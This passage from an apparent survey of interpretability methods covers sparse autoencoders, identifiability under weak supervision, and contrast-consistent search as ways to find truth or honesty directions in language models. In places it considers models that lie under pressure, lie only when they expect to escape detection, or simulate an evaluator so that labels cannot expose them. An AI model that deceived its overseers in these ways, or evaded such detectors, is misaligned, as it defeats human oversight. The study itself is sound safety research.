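A larger dictionary doesn't solve this, because broad concepts then split into narrower ones. Dorrell shows that, given enough entries, an optimal dictionary exists that uses a separate entry for every data point. The number of entries the researcher chooses therefore partly determines how finely the dictionary divides deception.

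### Whether two runs find the same features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can train an autoencoder twice and check whether it learns the same dictionary of features. If the dictionaries differ, at least one is not the correct list, but even matching dictionaries could both contain the same mistake, such as absorption.

Results so far are mixed on whether separately trained sparse autoencoders learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features appeared in different runs. Song and colleagues matched up the entries of TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.80. That figure is an average over all pairs rather than a share of matching features.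 Their autoencoders also had only 16,384 entries, and they had picked the training settings that gave the most agreement.

The findings also conflict on which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose, like Chen and colleagues, found TopK autoencoders less consistent than ones that penalize total strength, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. It is too early to treat either figure as a property of sparse autoencoders in general.

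Common features are more consistent than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a deception feature would tend to be stable if it strongly influenced what the model writes, even if deception is rare in ordinary text.

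Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs recover the same small subspaces but divide them up differently, so the unstable features aren't just noise. Within such a subspace, the data give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another, just as in the square of true, false, polite and rude sentences.

Different runs can disagree even when the features they learn are close to the true ones. In a simulation with 80 true features and 160 dictionary entries, Song and colleagues found that the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. With so many spare entries, several could represent the same feature about equally well, and which ones did so varied between runs.

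Nelson and colleagues tried to make autoencoders more stable with three successive changes. First, they allowed negative strengths, so one entry could represent both ends of a direction. Then they added a penalty for overlap among entries that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table shows the agreement between separate runs, where 1 is perfect. The columns for active entries give the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

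| Autoencoder | Artificial data, directions | Artificial data, active entries | Pythia-160M, directions | Pythia-160M, active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data generated from a sparse dictionary, combining all three changes gave almost perfect agreement. On the language model, the same combination had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least stable. For the ordinary TopK version, a score of 0.40 means that two runs shared about 23 of the 40 active entries.

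Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that the model's activations don't come from a fixed sparse dictionary, in which case there is no unique answer to find. Dorrell considers it an open question whether networks store information this way.

### Which entry is honesty?

Methods that use labels mostly do better than methods that don't. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on three Pythia models. For each of 27 concepts, they looked for the feature whose activity correlated most with the output of a probe trained with labels. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds. The highest average came from a new design that also encourages features to depend on one another in simple ways, since real concepts are often related.

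The labeled probe was the standard of comparison here, so an autoencoder could not have beaten it. The experiment in *From Isolation to Entanglement* is more informative because the concepts in its sentences were known. Labeled probes usually did better there too.

Greater stability doesn't necessarily make human concepts easier to find. Nelson and colleagues tested how accurately a few dictionary entries could identify concepts chosen in advance. All four of their autoencoders scored about 91%, despite large differences in stability.

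All these tests used labels to match entries to concepts. The recovery theorems don't provide that matching, because they guarantee recovery of the entries only up to their order. Even with a perfect dictionary of 131,000 entries, someone would still have to work out which entry, if any, represents honesty. An autoencoder that allows only positive strengths avoids part of the sign problem of contrast-consistent search, because each entry is either active or not. But someone would still have to find out whether an entry is active when the model is honest or when it is lying.

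The name people give an entry can depend on which texts they look at. Dorrell took an autoencoder trained for GPT-2 on web text and applied it to other kinds of text. One entry that had responded to islands and beaches responded to nested indentation in computer code.

An entry that is active in novels about liars and in reports of fraud trials could represent deception as a topic or the model's own deception. Ordinary text may contain many examples of the topic but few or none of the model deceiving anyone. To tell the two apart, someone has to supply cases where the model lies about an unrelated subject and cases where it honestly discusses lying, and has to know which are which.

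## The view that weak supervision is enough

The impossibility theorem of 2019 assumes that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no additional information. Real data often have more structure. Neighboring frames of a video share most of their content, and a text usually has a date and a publisher. People who believe weak supervision is enough think this structure can replace most labels.

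### Pairs that share something

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, study pairs of observations that have some factors in common. The first observation is *x*₁ = *g*(*z*), where *z* lists the values of *d* factors. The second keeps the values of a randomly chosen set *S* of factors, takes new random values for the other *k*, and passes the result through the same *g*. The learner sees both observations but not *S*. Their theorem has four main conditions:

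- The factors are independent and continuous.
- The function *g* is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The number *k* of factors that change is fixed and known.
- For every factor *i*, two independently drawn shared sets *S* and *S*′ have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone: *P*(*S* ∩ *S*′ = {*i*}) > 0.

With unlimited data, any model that satisfies these rules and reproduces the distribution of the pairs has the true factors, though they may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately.

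The disc example shows why pairs of images help. Single images weren't enough to distinguish size and brightness from versions of these factors rotated by 45 degrees. But if two discs have the same brightness and their sizes differ by 1, both rotated factors differ by 0.71. This breaks the rule that exactly one factor changes within a pair, so we can reject the rotated factors.

The fourth condition is easiest to see with three concepts, say truth, tone and length. If each pair changes only one of them, there are three possible shared sets:

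| What changes | Shared set |
|---|---|
| Truth | {tone, length} |
| Tone | {truth, length} |
| Length | {truth, tone} |

The first two sets share only length, the first and third share only tone, and the last two share only truth. The condition therefore holds without anyone recording what changed in each pair. It also holds if each pair changes two concepts, because the sets of shared concepts are then {truth}, {tone} and {length}.

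Suppose instead that truth and tone always change together, so that each pair differs either in both of them or only in length. The shared sets are then {length} and {truth, tone}, and their overlap never isolates truth or tone. The pairs can't distinguish truth and tone from two rotated mixtures of them, because the mixtures also change together and stay the same together. This can be true even if truth and tone are uncorrelated, with each taking a new value independently of the other whenever they change, because separating them requires pairs in which one changes without the other.

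Locatello and colleagues didn't tell the algorithm how many factors had changed between the two images in a pair. It compared the two lists of numbers that the network produced for the images, treated the coordinates that differed least as shared, and averaged them. The researchers trained 6,000 networks on five image datasets, including versions that were told which factors were shared. On one dataset, the median disentanglement score was 94.6% for their better adaptive method and 70.9% for the best unsupervised method. The scores were 54.0% and 27.8% on a second dataset, but only 33.8% and 32.7% on a third.

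Networks that rebuilt the paired images well tended to be the disentangled ones, so the researchers could also identify good networks without labels, which had been impossible in the 2019 study. Wrong information about which factors had changed did more harm than no information. A method that was told one factor had changed when several had did worse than it did with complete information, while the adaptive method had to work out the changes for itself.

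### What each kind of supervision guarantees

Sometimes people do know what a pair has in common. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this case by splitting disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is *consistent* with truth if truth stays fixed whenever the coordinate does. It is *restricted* to truth if changing the coordinate, with the others held fixed, changes nothing except truth.

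They prove that three kinds of information about a factor guarantee consistency if the learned model reproduces the data exactly: labels for the factor, pairs of examples known to share it, and comparisons of which of two examples has more of it. None of them guarantees restrictiveness. For example, let truth *T* and politeness *P* be independent fair coin flips, and suppose that labels force the first coordinate to equal *T*. The second coordinate could still be *T* XOR *P*, because (*T*, *T* XOR *P*) has the same distribution as (*T*, *P*). Flipping the first coordinate while holding the second fixed would then change politeness as well as truth.

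Consistency is enough for a lie detector, because it makes the detector's reading depend only on truth. Restrictiveness matters for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. Steering with a direction that isn't restricted to honesty may also change how polite the model's responses are.

Ideal contrast pairs, in which only truth changes, instead guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. If half the statements on each subject are true, a coordinate can mean "true" for geography and "false" for history and still pass every test based on these pairs.

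Researchers can also combine different sources of supervision. Shu and colleagues show that if one collection of pairs changes truth and tone, and another changes truth and length, using both guarantees restrictiveness for truth. They tested six such combinations on images, and five gave the predicted result. They traced the exception to a network that had failed to reproduce the data.

In practice, consistency and restrictiveness often occur together. They were strongly correlated across 864 networks, even though each network was trained to have only one of the two properties for one factor. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the networks' inductive bias, and suspect that it led earlier researchers to believe that labels for a factor were enough to disentangle that factor.

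### Knowing where or when the data arose

Another kind of weak supervision is a side variable, recorded alongside each observation. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proposes a method in which this variable can be the time, the earlier history of a signal or any other available information. The method trains a classifier to tell real pairs of data and side variable from pairs in which the side variable is shuffled.

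Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the theory to noisy data. They assume the factors are independent once we know the side variable *u*, and that *u* affects each factor's distribution. If *k* numbers describe the distribution of each of *n* factors, *u* must take at least *nk* + 1 values that alter these numbers in sufficiently different ways. Ten Gaussian factors whose means and variances both vary would need 21 values, for example 21 different publishers.

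In the disc example, suppose that size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1 in one collection of images. The covariance of the two rotated factors is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they aren't independent, and we can reject them. If the collections differ only in their average size and brightness, both variances can be 1 in every collection, and the covariance of the rotated factors is then always zero. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can't be removed when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change.

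On artificial data with five factors and 40 time segments, their method recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the segments failed. The result doesn't carry over directly to text. The researchers claimed in the published paper that it also covered discrete observations, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. A language model's activations are continuous, which avoids that problem. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because it would require honesty and tone to be unrelated within each publisher's texts, and a dishonest advertisement may well be more enthusiastic than an honest one.

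*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that guarantees are possible without assuming a particular type of distribution, as long as the concepts differ enough between classes of data. It is less clear how much data these methods need. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantees for side variables assume unlimited data.

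### A test on a real device

Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers generated to fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a tunnel containing a colored light, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. They controlled the light's three color levels and the two polarizer angles, so they knew the five true factors. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five from the images.

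The researchers tested one method that learns from deliberate changes to single factors, one that learns from several views of the same situation, and one that learns from sequences over time. None recovered the factors consistently. The first method reached an average correlation of 0.285 with the true factors. When they replaced the camera images with very similar ones from a noiseless simulator, it reached 0.891, so ordinary noise was probably enough to make it fail. The second method couldn't separate the two polarizer angles, even when one of its views included a sensor that measured one angle almost perfectly.

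The theorems are sound, but these failures show that the methods can fail even when an assumption is nearly true. Concepts may be easier to find in language models in one respect, because the models have already turned text into activations in which many concepts seem to lie along straight lines.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues use that linearity. Their sparse shift autoencoder differs from an ordinary sparse autoencoder in that it learns from the differences between activations. It works in three steps:

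1. Run two texts through the model and subtract one activation from the other. Any concept that is the same in both texts cancels out.
2. Use a linear encoder to turn this difference into a list of numbers, ideally one for each concept that can change, and a linear decoder to rebuild the difference from the list.
3. Train both to rebuild the differences as accurately as possible, while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the list below a limit.

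A count is hard to optimize, so in practice they limit the sum of the entries' sizes.

The guarantee requires four assumptions. The first is that activations depend linearly on concepts. If so, the difference between two activations is the sum of the directions of the concepts that changed, each multiplied by how much that concept changed.

The second is that none of these directions is a combination of the others. So if an activation has 2,000 numbers, at most 2,000 concepts can change within the pairs. The model may represent many more, as long as the rest stay the same within every pair.

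The third is that the changes across all pairs together cover every dimension of the space of changing concepts. For example, if tone always rose by exactly twice as much as length, the changes would cover only one dimension instead of two.

The fourth condition is that, for any two concepts, each changes without the other in some pairs. The amounts of change must also vary continuously, so that the probability of their lining up exactly is zero.

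The first three assumptions narrow the possible solutions to linear mixtures of the true concepts. Sparsity then selects the right one. Suppose the encoder's honesty entry actually measures honesty plus half of tone. In pairs where tone changes and honesty doesn't, this entry is nonzero when it should be zero, which raises the count of nonzero entries. The mixture could offset this only if a change in honesty exactly canceled half the change in tone in some other pairs, and the fourth assumption rules that out. Mixing concepts therefore always raises the average count. If the limit on that average equals the true average number of changing concepts, only the true solution meets it, up to order and scale.

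Truth is usually yes-or-no, however, so its changes don't vary continuously. The square of true, false, polite and rude sentences shows what can go wrong. This table gives the differences between its corners, leaving out the ones that only reverse the signs:

| What changes | Difference | Entries needed with truth and politeness directions | Entries needed with ordinary axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
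| Politeness | (2, −2) | 1 | 2 |
| Both, from false and rude to true and polite | (4, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Both, from false and polite to true and rude | (0, 4) | 2 | 1 |

For yes-or-no concepts, the method's success depends on how often the concepts change together. If most pairs change only one concept, the truth and politeness directions give the sparser description. If most pairs change both, the ordinary axes give the sparser description, and the method would return two mixtures of truth and politeness. When pairs are drawn at random from different corners, only a third change both, so the method would succeed. With continuous changes, a difference that involves both concepts would almost never fall exactly on an axis, so the correct directions would give the sparser description even if few pairs changed only one concept.

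### Results on language models

Joshi and colleagues tested their method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They measured how strongly the learned entries correlated with the known concepts, where 1 is perfect. They compared it with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders for the same model, and with a linear probe trained with labels.

| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Labeled probe |
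|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine and feminine words | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words differing in gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English words with French or German translations | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

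The method did best on word pairs, especially when the concepts were related, and there it beat the labeled probe. On the four datasets of longer texts, it was slightly to moderately better than GemmaScope but worse than the labeled probe. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it scored 0.43 for sycophancy, below the 0.49 of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The TruthfulQA result provides little evidence about whether the method can separate truth from other concepts. The researchers describe those pairs as varying in only one concept, so whoever built them had already separated truth from the rest. The researchers suggest that in practice one could pair any two prompts from a dataset. But two random prompts may differ in topic, style, speaker and much else, so the number of changing concepts could exceed what the second assumption allows.

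Users also won't know how many concepts change. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.69 when the encoder had more entries than there were changing concepts. But steering became more accurate with the extra entries, so a lower correlation doesn't always mean the directions are less useful.

The directions did transfer to new material. A direction the method learned from English and French names of occupations also worked on names of household objects, where directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. In another experiment, adding a gender direction led Gemma to use more female pronouns when it continued sentences about chief executives. However, the researchers identified that direction by choosing the learned one that correlated most with gender labels.

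### Can anyone collect the right pairs for honesty?

Pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to build, even for simple concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses pairs such as "add" and "adding" and stresses this difficulty. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) notes a similar difficulty with word pairs for gender, number, comparison, tense and negation, though its method recovered similar directions within each category, with an average correlation above 0.86.

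Honesty is harder because it depends on the model's belief as well as its answer. For a yes-or-no question about a fixed fact, changing only one of them changes whether the model is honest, but changing both does not.

| Pair | Truth of the answer | Belief | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer, same belief | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Same answer, different belief | Same | Changes | Changes |
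| Different answer, different belief | Changes | Changes | Same |

If the pairs only cover questions to which the model knows the answer, truth and honesty change together in every pair, and the theorems fail. Separating the two requires pairs in which the model's belief changes, perhaps because one of the prompts contains misleading evidence. The model must also produce the answers itself, because it isn't lying when it reads a false sentence written by a researcher.

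One way to get such answers is to ask the same question with and without pressure to lie, as the MASK benchmark does. The model will lie in some cases and resist in others, and nobody needs to know which. The honesty entry can exclude pressure even though honesty never changes unless the pressure does, because the proof for sparse shift autoencoders applies to each entry separately. The honesty entry can't include pressure if pressure changes and honesty doesn't in some pairs, as happens when the model resists.

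The steering direction has no such protection and could combine honesty with pressure, because honesty never changes alone in any pair. This is the same difference as the one between consistency and restrictiveness. Pairs might therefore be good enough for detecting a model's lies even if they are inadequate for making it more honest.

So people may not need to know which texts are honest, but they do need to know something about the other concepts that vary across the texts. Any concept that changes only when honesty changes can contaminate the honesty entry. Some of these concepts would be harmless, such as the model's awareness that it is lying, but others would not. For example, if the model lies only when it expects to get away with it, the entry might partly measure that expectation, and it would then miss lies that the model expects to be caught telling. To check for such a concept,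 someone has to think of it first and then find cases in which it varies independently of honesty.

All of this also assumes that the model represents honesty linearly and that honesty being a yes-or-no concept doesn't cause problems. Joshi and colleagues didn't test honesty, and their modest results for sycophancy and refusal are a reason to be cautious.

### How many labels are left to collect

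Even when these methods isolate honesty, someone still has to find its entry among the others. This takes labels, but surprisingly few. Suppose that there are *m* candidates and that each wrong one agrees with any given label by chance half the time. After *n* labels, the expected number of wrong candidates that have agreed with every label is about

*m* · 2⁻ⁿ

With 16,384 candidates, 10 labels leave about 16 wrong ones on average, and 24 labels leave about 0.001. Doubling the number of candidates requires only one more label. If the candidates' orientations are also unknown, each candidate counts twice, which also requires one more label.

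In a space with thousands of dimensions, infinitely many directions will usually separate 24 labeled texts perfectly, so training a probe on these labels alone does little to pick out the right one. Isolating the concepts first rules out most of these directions by narrowing the choice to a short list of candidates.

The correct candidate may disagree with some labels, which the calculation doesn't account for. If it is right 90% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of matching all 24. We could instead use 60 labels and accept any candidate with at most 12 disagreements. The correct one would then pass more than 99% of the time, and we would expect about 0.03 wrong ones to pass.

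In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) prove a more general result for concepts that take numerical values. They start with a representation that has already isolated the underlying variables, then use labels to match each variable to a named concept. The number of labels they need also grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Their theorem requires the correlation between any two variables to be below 1/14 (about 0.07), and correlations between real concepts will often exceed that. In their experiments, the method still worked well with few labels, even when the representation had not fully isolated the variables.

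Correlated candidates are the main weakness of the simple formula too, because they agree with the labels far more than half the time. Suppose one entry represents what most people believe, and this matches the truth for 90% of the labeled statements. It has an 8% chance of matching all 24 randomly chosen labels, the same as a truth entry that is right 90% of the time. But a single label on a popular misconception would rule it out. A few labels on statements where the plausible candidates disagree are therefore more useful than thousands on easy ones.

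People can only provide such labels where they know the answer. If two candidates agree on everything people can check and differ only on harder questions, the formula no longer applies, because the wrong candidate agrees with every label with probability 1. An evaluation simulator, which represents what the evaluator would judge correct, matches every label the evaluator gives, so no number of these labels can rule it out.

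## Does logical consistency pick out truth or any yes/no feature?

The first disagreement is over whether logical consistency can distinguish truth from other features. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) because they believed that few features besides truth give opposite readings for the two answers to a question. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the DeepMind talk, proves that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth can.

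### Two theorems about the loss

CCS looks for a probe with a low value of [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)², where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are its readings for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question *q*. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if the question has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything, such as whether the question starts with the letter I. Theorem 1 concerns the probe with *p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*). To prove it, we only have to put these values into the formulas:

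- The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.
- The probe's answer to the question is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*.

So the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and *h* determines the probe's answer to every question. (A real probe's outputs only approach 0 and 1, so its loss only approaches zero.) "Are cats mammals?" doesn't start with I, so the probe in this example gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", which is perfectly consistent and confident but wrong.

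A question starts with the same letter whichever answer follows it, but the probe can still give the two answers opposite readings because its input also includes the answer. It can give a high reading when the question starts with I and the answer is "Yes", or when the question starts with another letter and the answer is "No". The same XOR trick turned truth into "Alice is mistaken" in the two-bit example.

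One might reply that no real probe reaches a loss of zero, and that truth might still come closest. Theorem 2 closes off this reply. It starts from any probe *p*, however imperfect, and any set of yes/no answers *g*. Wherever the probe's answer differs from *g*, replace both of its readings by 1 minus their value. In symbols,

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ⊕ [*f*(*q*) ⊕ *g*(*q*)]

where *f*(*q*) is the original probe's answer and *a* ⊕ *b* = (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*, which extends XOR to numbers between 0 and 1. The new probe gives exactly the answers in *g* and has the same loss as the old one.

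| Original *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Original answer | Answer in *g* | New *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | yes | yes | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | no | yes | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | yes | no | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.08 |

The second theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1, so a probe forced to give the same reading to every text would do best with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias. They replace the term with min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², which stays the same when each reading *p* becomes 1 − *p*. With that change, a probe for any other property can have exactly the same loss as the truth probe.

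### Does it help that the probes are linear?

The theorems allow any probe, even one that looks up each question in a list, but CCS uses linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that a linear probe can express the probes they construct. Counting dimensions shows that this depends mainly on the number of questions.

Suppose *N* questions give 2*N* activations of *d* numbers each, where 2*N* is no larger than *d* and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Without centering, a linear probe could produce any list of 2*N* readings. CCS centers the activations, which makes the "Yes" activations add up to zero, and likewise the "No" activations. With the offset *b* set to 0, the only restrictions on the readings before the σ function are that the "Yes" readings must add up to zero and so must the "No" readings.

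Now take any labeling that says "yes" to *k* of the questions and "no" to the rest, and give the "Yes" versions these readings:

- *M*(*N* − *k*) if the label is "yes"
- −*Mk* if the label is "no"

They add up to *kM*(*N* − *k*) − (*N* − *k*)*Mk* = 0, as required. Each "No" version gets the opposite reading, so those add up to zero too. As *M* grows, σ pushes every probability toward 0 or 1, and the loss approaches zero.

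The construction fails only if every label is the same. All the "Yes" readings would then have to be positive and all the "No" readings negative, or the reverse, but centering gives both halves the same average reading, *b*. This exception can affect truth too, because a real dataset may consist almost entirely of questions with the same answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can impair the method.

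With *d* = 4,096 and *N* = 1,000, a linear probe can therefore bring the loss as close to zero as we like for all but two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, so requiring the probe to be linear rules out almost none of them.

Consistency rules out most arbitrary labelings when there are many more questions than activation dimensions. To get a loss near zero on every question, a probe must give the two versions of each question readings of opposite sign, so a single direction has to separate the differences between versions according to the labels. In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for the share of labelings for which such a direction exists. With *N* questions and *d* dimensions, this share equals the chance that *N* − 1 fair coin flips produce fewer than *d* heads. For *d* = 4,096, it is one half with 8,192 questions and less than one in 10¹⁶⁰⁰ with 20,000.

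Linearity is therefore a real assumption when there is enough data, but it isn't specific to truth. It favors any feature the model represents linearly in the right way, which could include sentiment, topic or somebody's opinion.

Even with little data, training may not find all the probes that the count shows exist. Fitting an arbitrary labeling usually takes large weights on directions along which the activations barely vary, while training starts from small random weights and stops after a limited number of steps. The probes of Burns and colleagues also worked on datasets they weren't trained on, which a probe for an arbitrary labeling wouldn't do. So something besides the loss must be steering training toward meaningful features. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which depend on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and they tested whether these biases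 lead to truth.

### What the probes learned instead

The experiments used three models that are now well out of date: Chinchilla (a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters), the smaller T5, and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions). The researchers compared CCS with the top principal component and with *k*-means, a standard clustering method. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

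The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts about film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. All the methods had identified the reviews' sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% on Chinchilla, the level of random guessing. The principal component and *k*-means separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting weights, so the feature each probe found depended on chance.

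The outcome depended on the dataset and the model. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the principal component and *k*-means still mostly found the correct answer on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the added words. The added words had less effect on Flan-T5.

In the second experiment, Alice gave her opinion of each review, and the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A single mention of her opinion misled the methods on Chinchilla and T5, while misleading them on Flan-T5 took several repetitions. Using a different layer of Chinchilla did not change the result.

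Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have done something simpler than find Alice's beliefs. Her opinion contains the word "positive" or "negative", and so does the answer at the end of the prompt, so a probe could score perfectly on Alice's opinion by checking whether the two words match.

The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states her opinion of the text in question. The prompt shows three examples of her identifying topics and explains that she dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Half of the texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on the other texts. The principal component and *k*-means mostly gave the right answer on both kinds of text. Alice's bias didn't mislead the probes on Flan-T5, while the CCS probes on T5 seem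 mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company.

In the last of these experiments, the researchers varied the instructions in TruthfulQA prompts instead of adding a distracting feature. Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, whether or not it also attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". The differences were less consistent for the other two models. The researchers argue that if a method had found the model's knowledge, its results shouldn't depend on such instructions.

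This last argument is weaker than the others because the instructions might change what the model computes about each answer. A later replication on a different dataset helps address this concern. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) found that a probe trained with labels reached 81% accuracy on Mistral-7B under all three prompts, while the accuracy of CCS ranged from 66% to 76%. The correct answers were equally easy to read from the activations under all three prompts, and only the label-free methods had more trouble finding them under the plain prompt.

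Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component agreed on more individual answers than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This is further evidence that the law of negation contributes little to CCS's success.

### Removing the distraction

"Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so subtracting one activation from the other ought to remove it. Laurito and colleagues explain how it can survive. A model may have separate directions for the answer, for the added word and for the XOR of the two. Suppose that it does, and that each is 1 or −1:

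| End of the prompt | Answer, word, combination | After ordinary centering | After centering within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Ordinary centering removes the answer, as intended. But the third number still has opposite values in the two versions of each prompt, and its sign in the "positive" version differs between "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. CCS therefore can't distinguish it from a truth feature.

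Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair. The answer, its combination with the word, and truth all cancel out, so the average is (0, 1, 0) for "Banana" and (0, −1, 0) for "Shed". A clustering algorithm can then separate the two groups without labels. Within each group, the method centers and rescales the "positive" and "negative" activations separately. This removes the distraction but keeps truth, because truth varies within both groups.

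They tested this on Mistral-7B, with 50 CCS probes per setting.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| The same, told to be literal | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
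| The same, as Professor Smith | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering helped a great deal with the random words, and it helped CCS with Alice's opinion. It didn't make the methods less sensitive to the instructions. Laurito and colleagues stress that clustering doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

Their results also make the original failures look less severe. On Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes learned Alice's stated opinion, although the probes' average accuracy on sentiment was close to guessing. The effect was more common on other models, but weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried, and ordinary CCS was highly accurate in that experiment.

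Cluster normalization addresses the experimental results more than the theorems. In the dimension count, it adds the restriction that the readings must sum to zero within each cluster, so a labeling can get close to zero loss only if it includes both "yes" and "no" in every cluster. This rules out "Banana" against "Shed" but leaves every labeling that varies within every cluster, whether or not it relates to truth. It can also rule out truth, because the researchers allowed clusters as small as five questions, and if the right answers are random and evenly split, one such cluster in 16 will have the same answer throughout.

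### Adding more logic

Another reply is to require more of the probe than consistency under negation. "*A* and *B*" must be true exactly when both parts are, and "*A* or *B*" when at least one is. Rules like these change the loss, so Theorem 1 no longer applies as stated. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that whales aren't mammals and that spiders are insects, and that we add "Banana" or "Shed" to each statement at random:

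| Statement | True | Alice believes it | Ends in "Banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spiders are insects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales are mammals and spiders are insects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whales are mammals or spiders are insects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column breaks the rule for "and" because both parts have a 1 but the combined statement has a 0. The new rules therefore exclude this distraction. They also determine which end of a direction means "true", as in the test with "and" that Burns and colleagues sketched.

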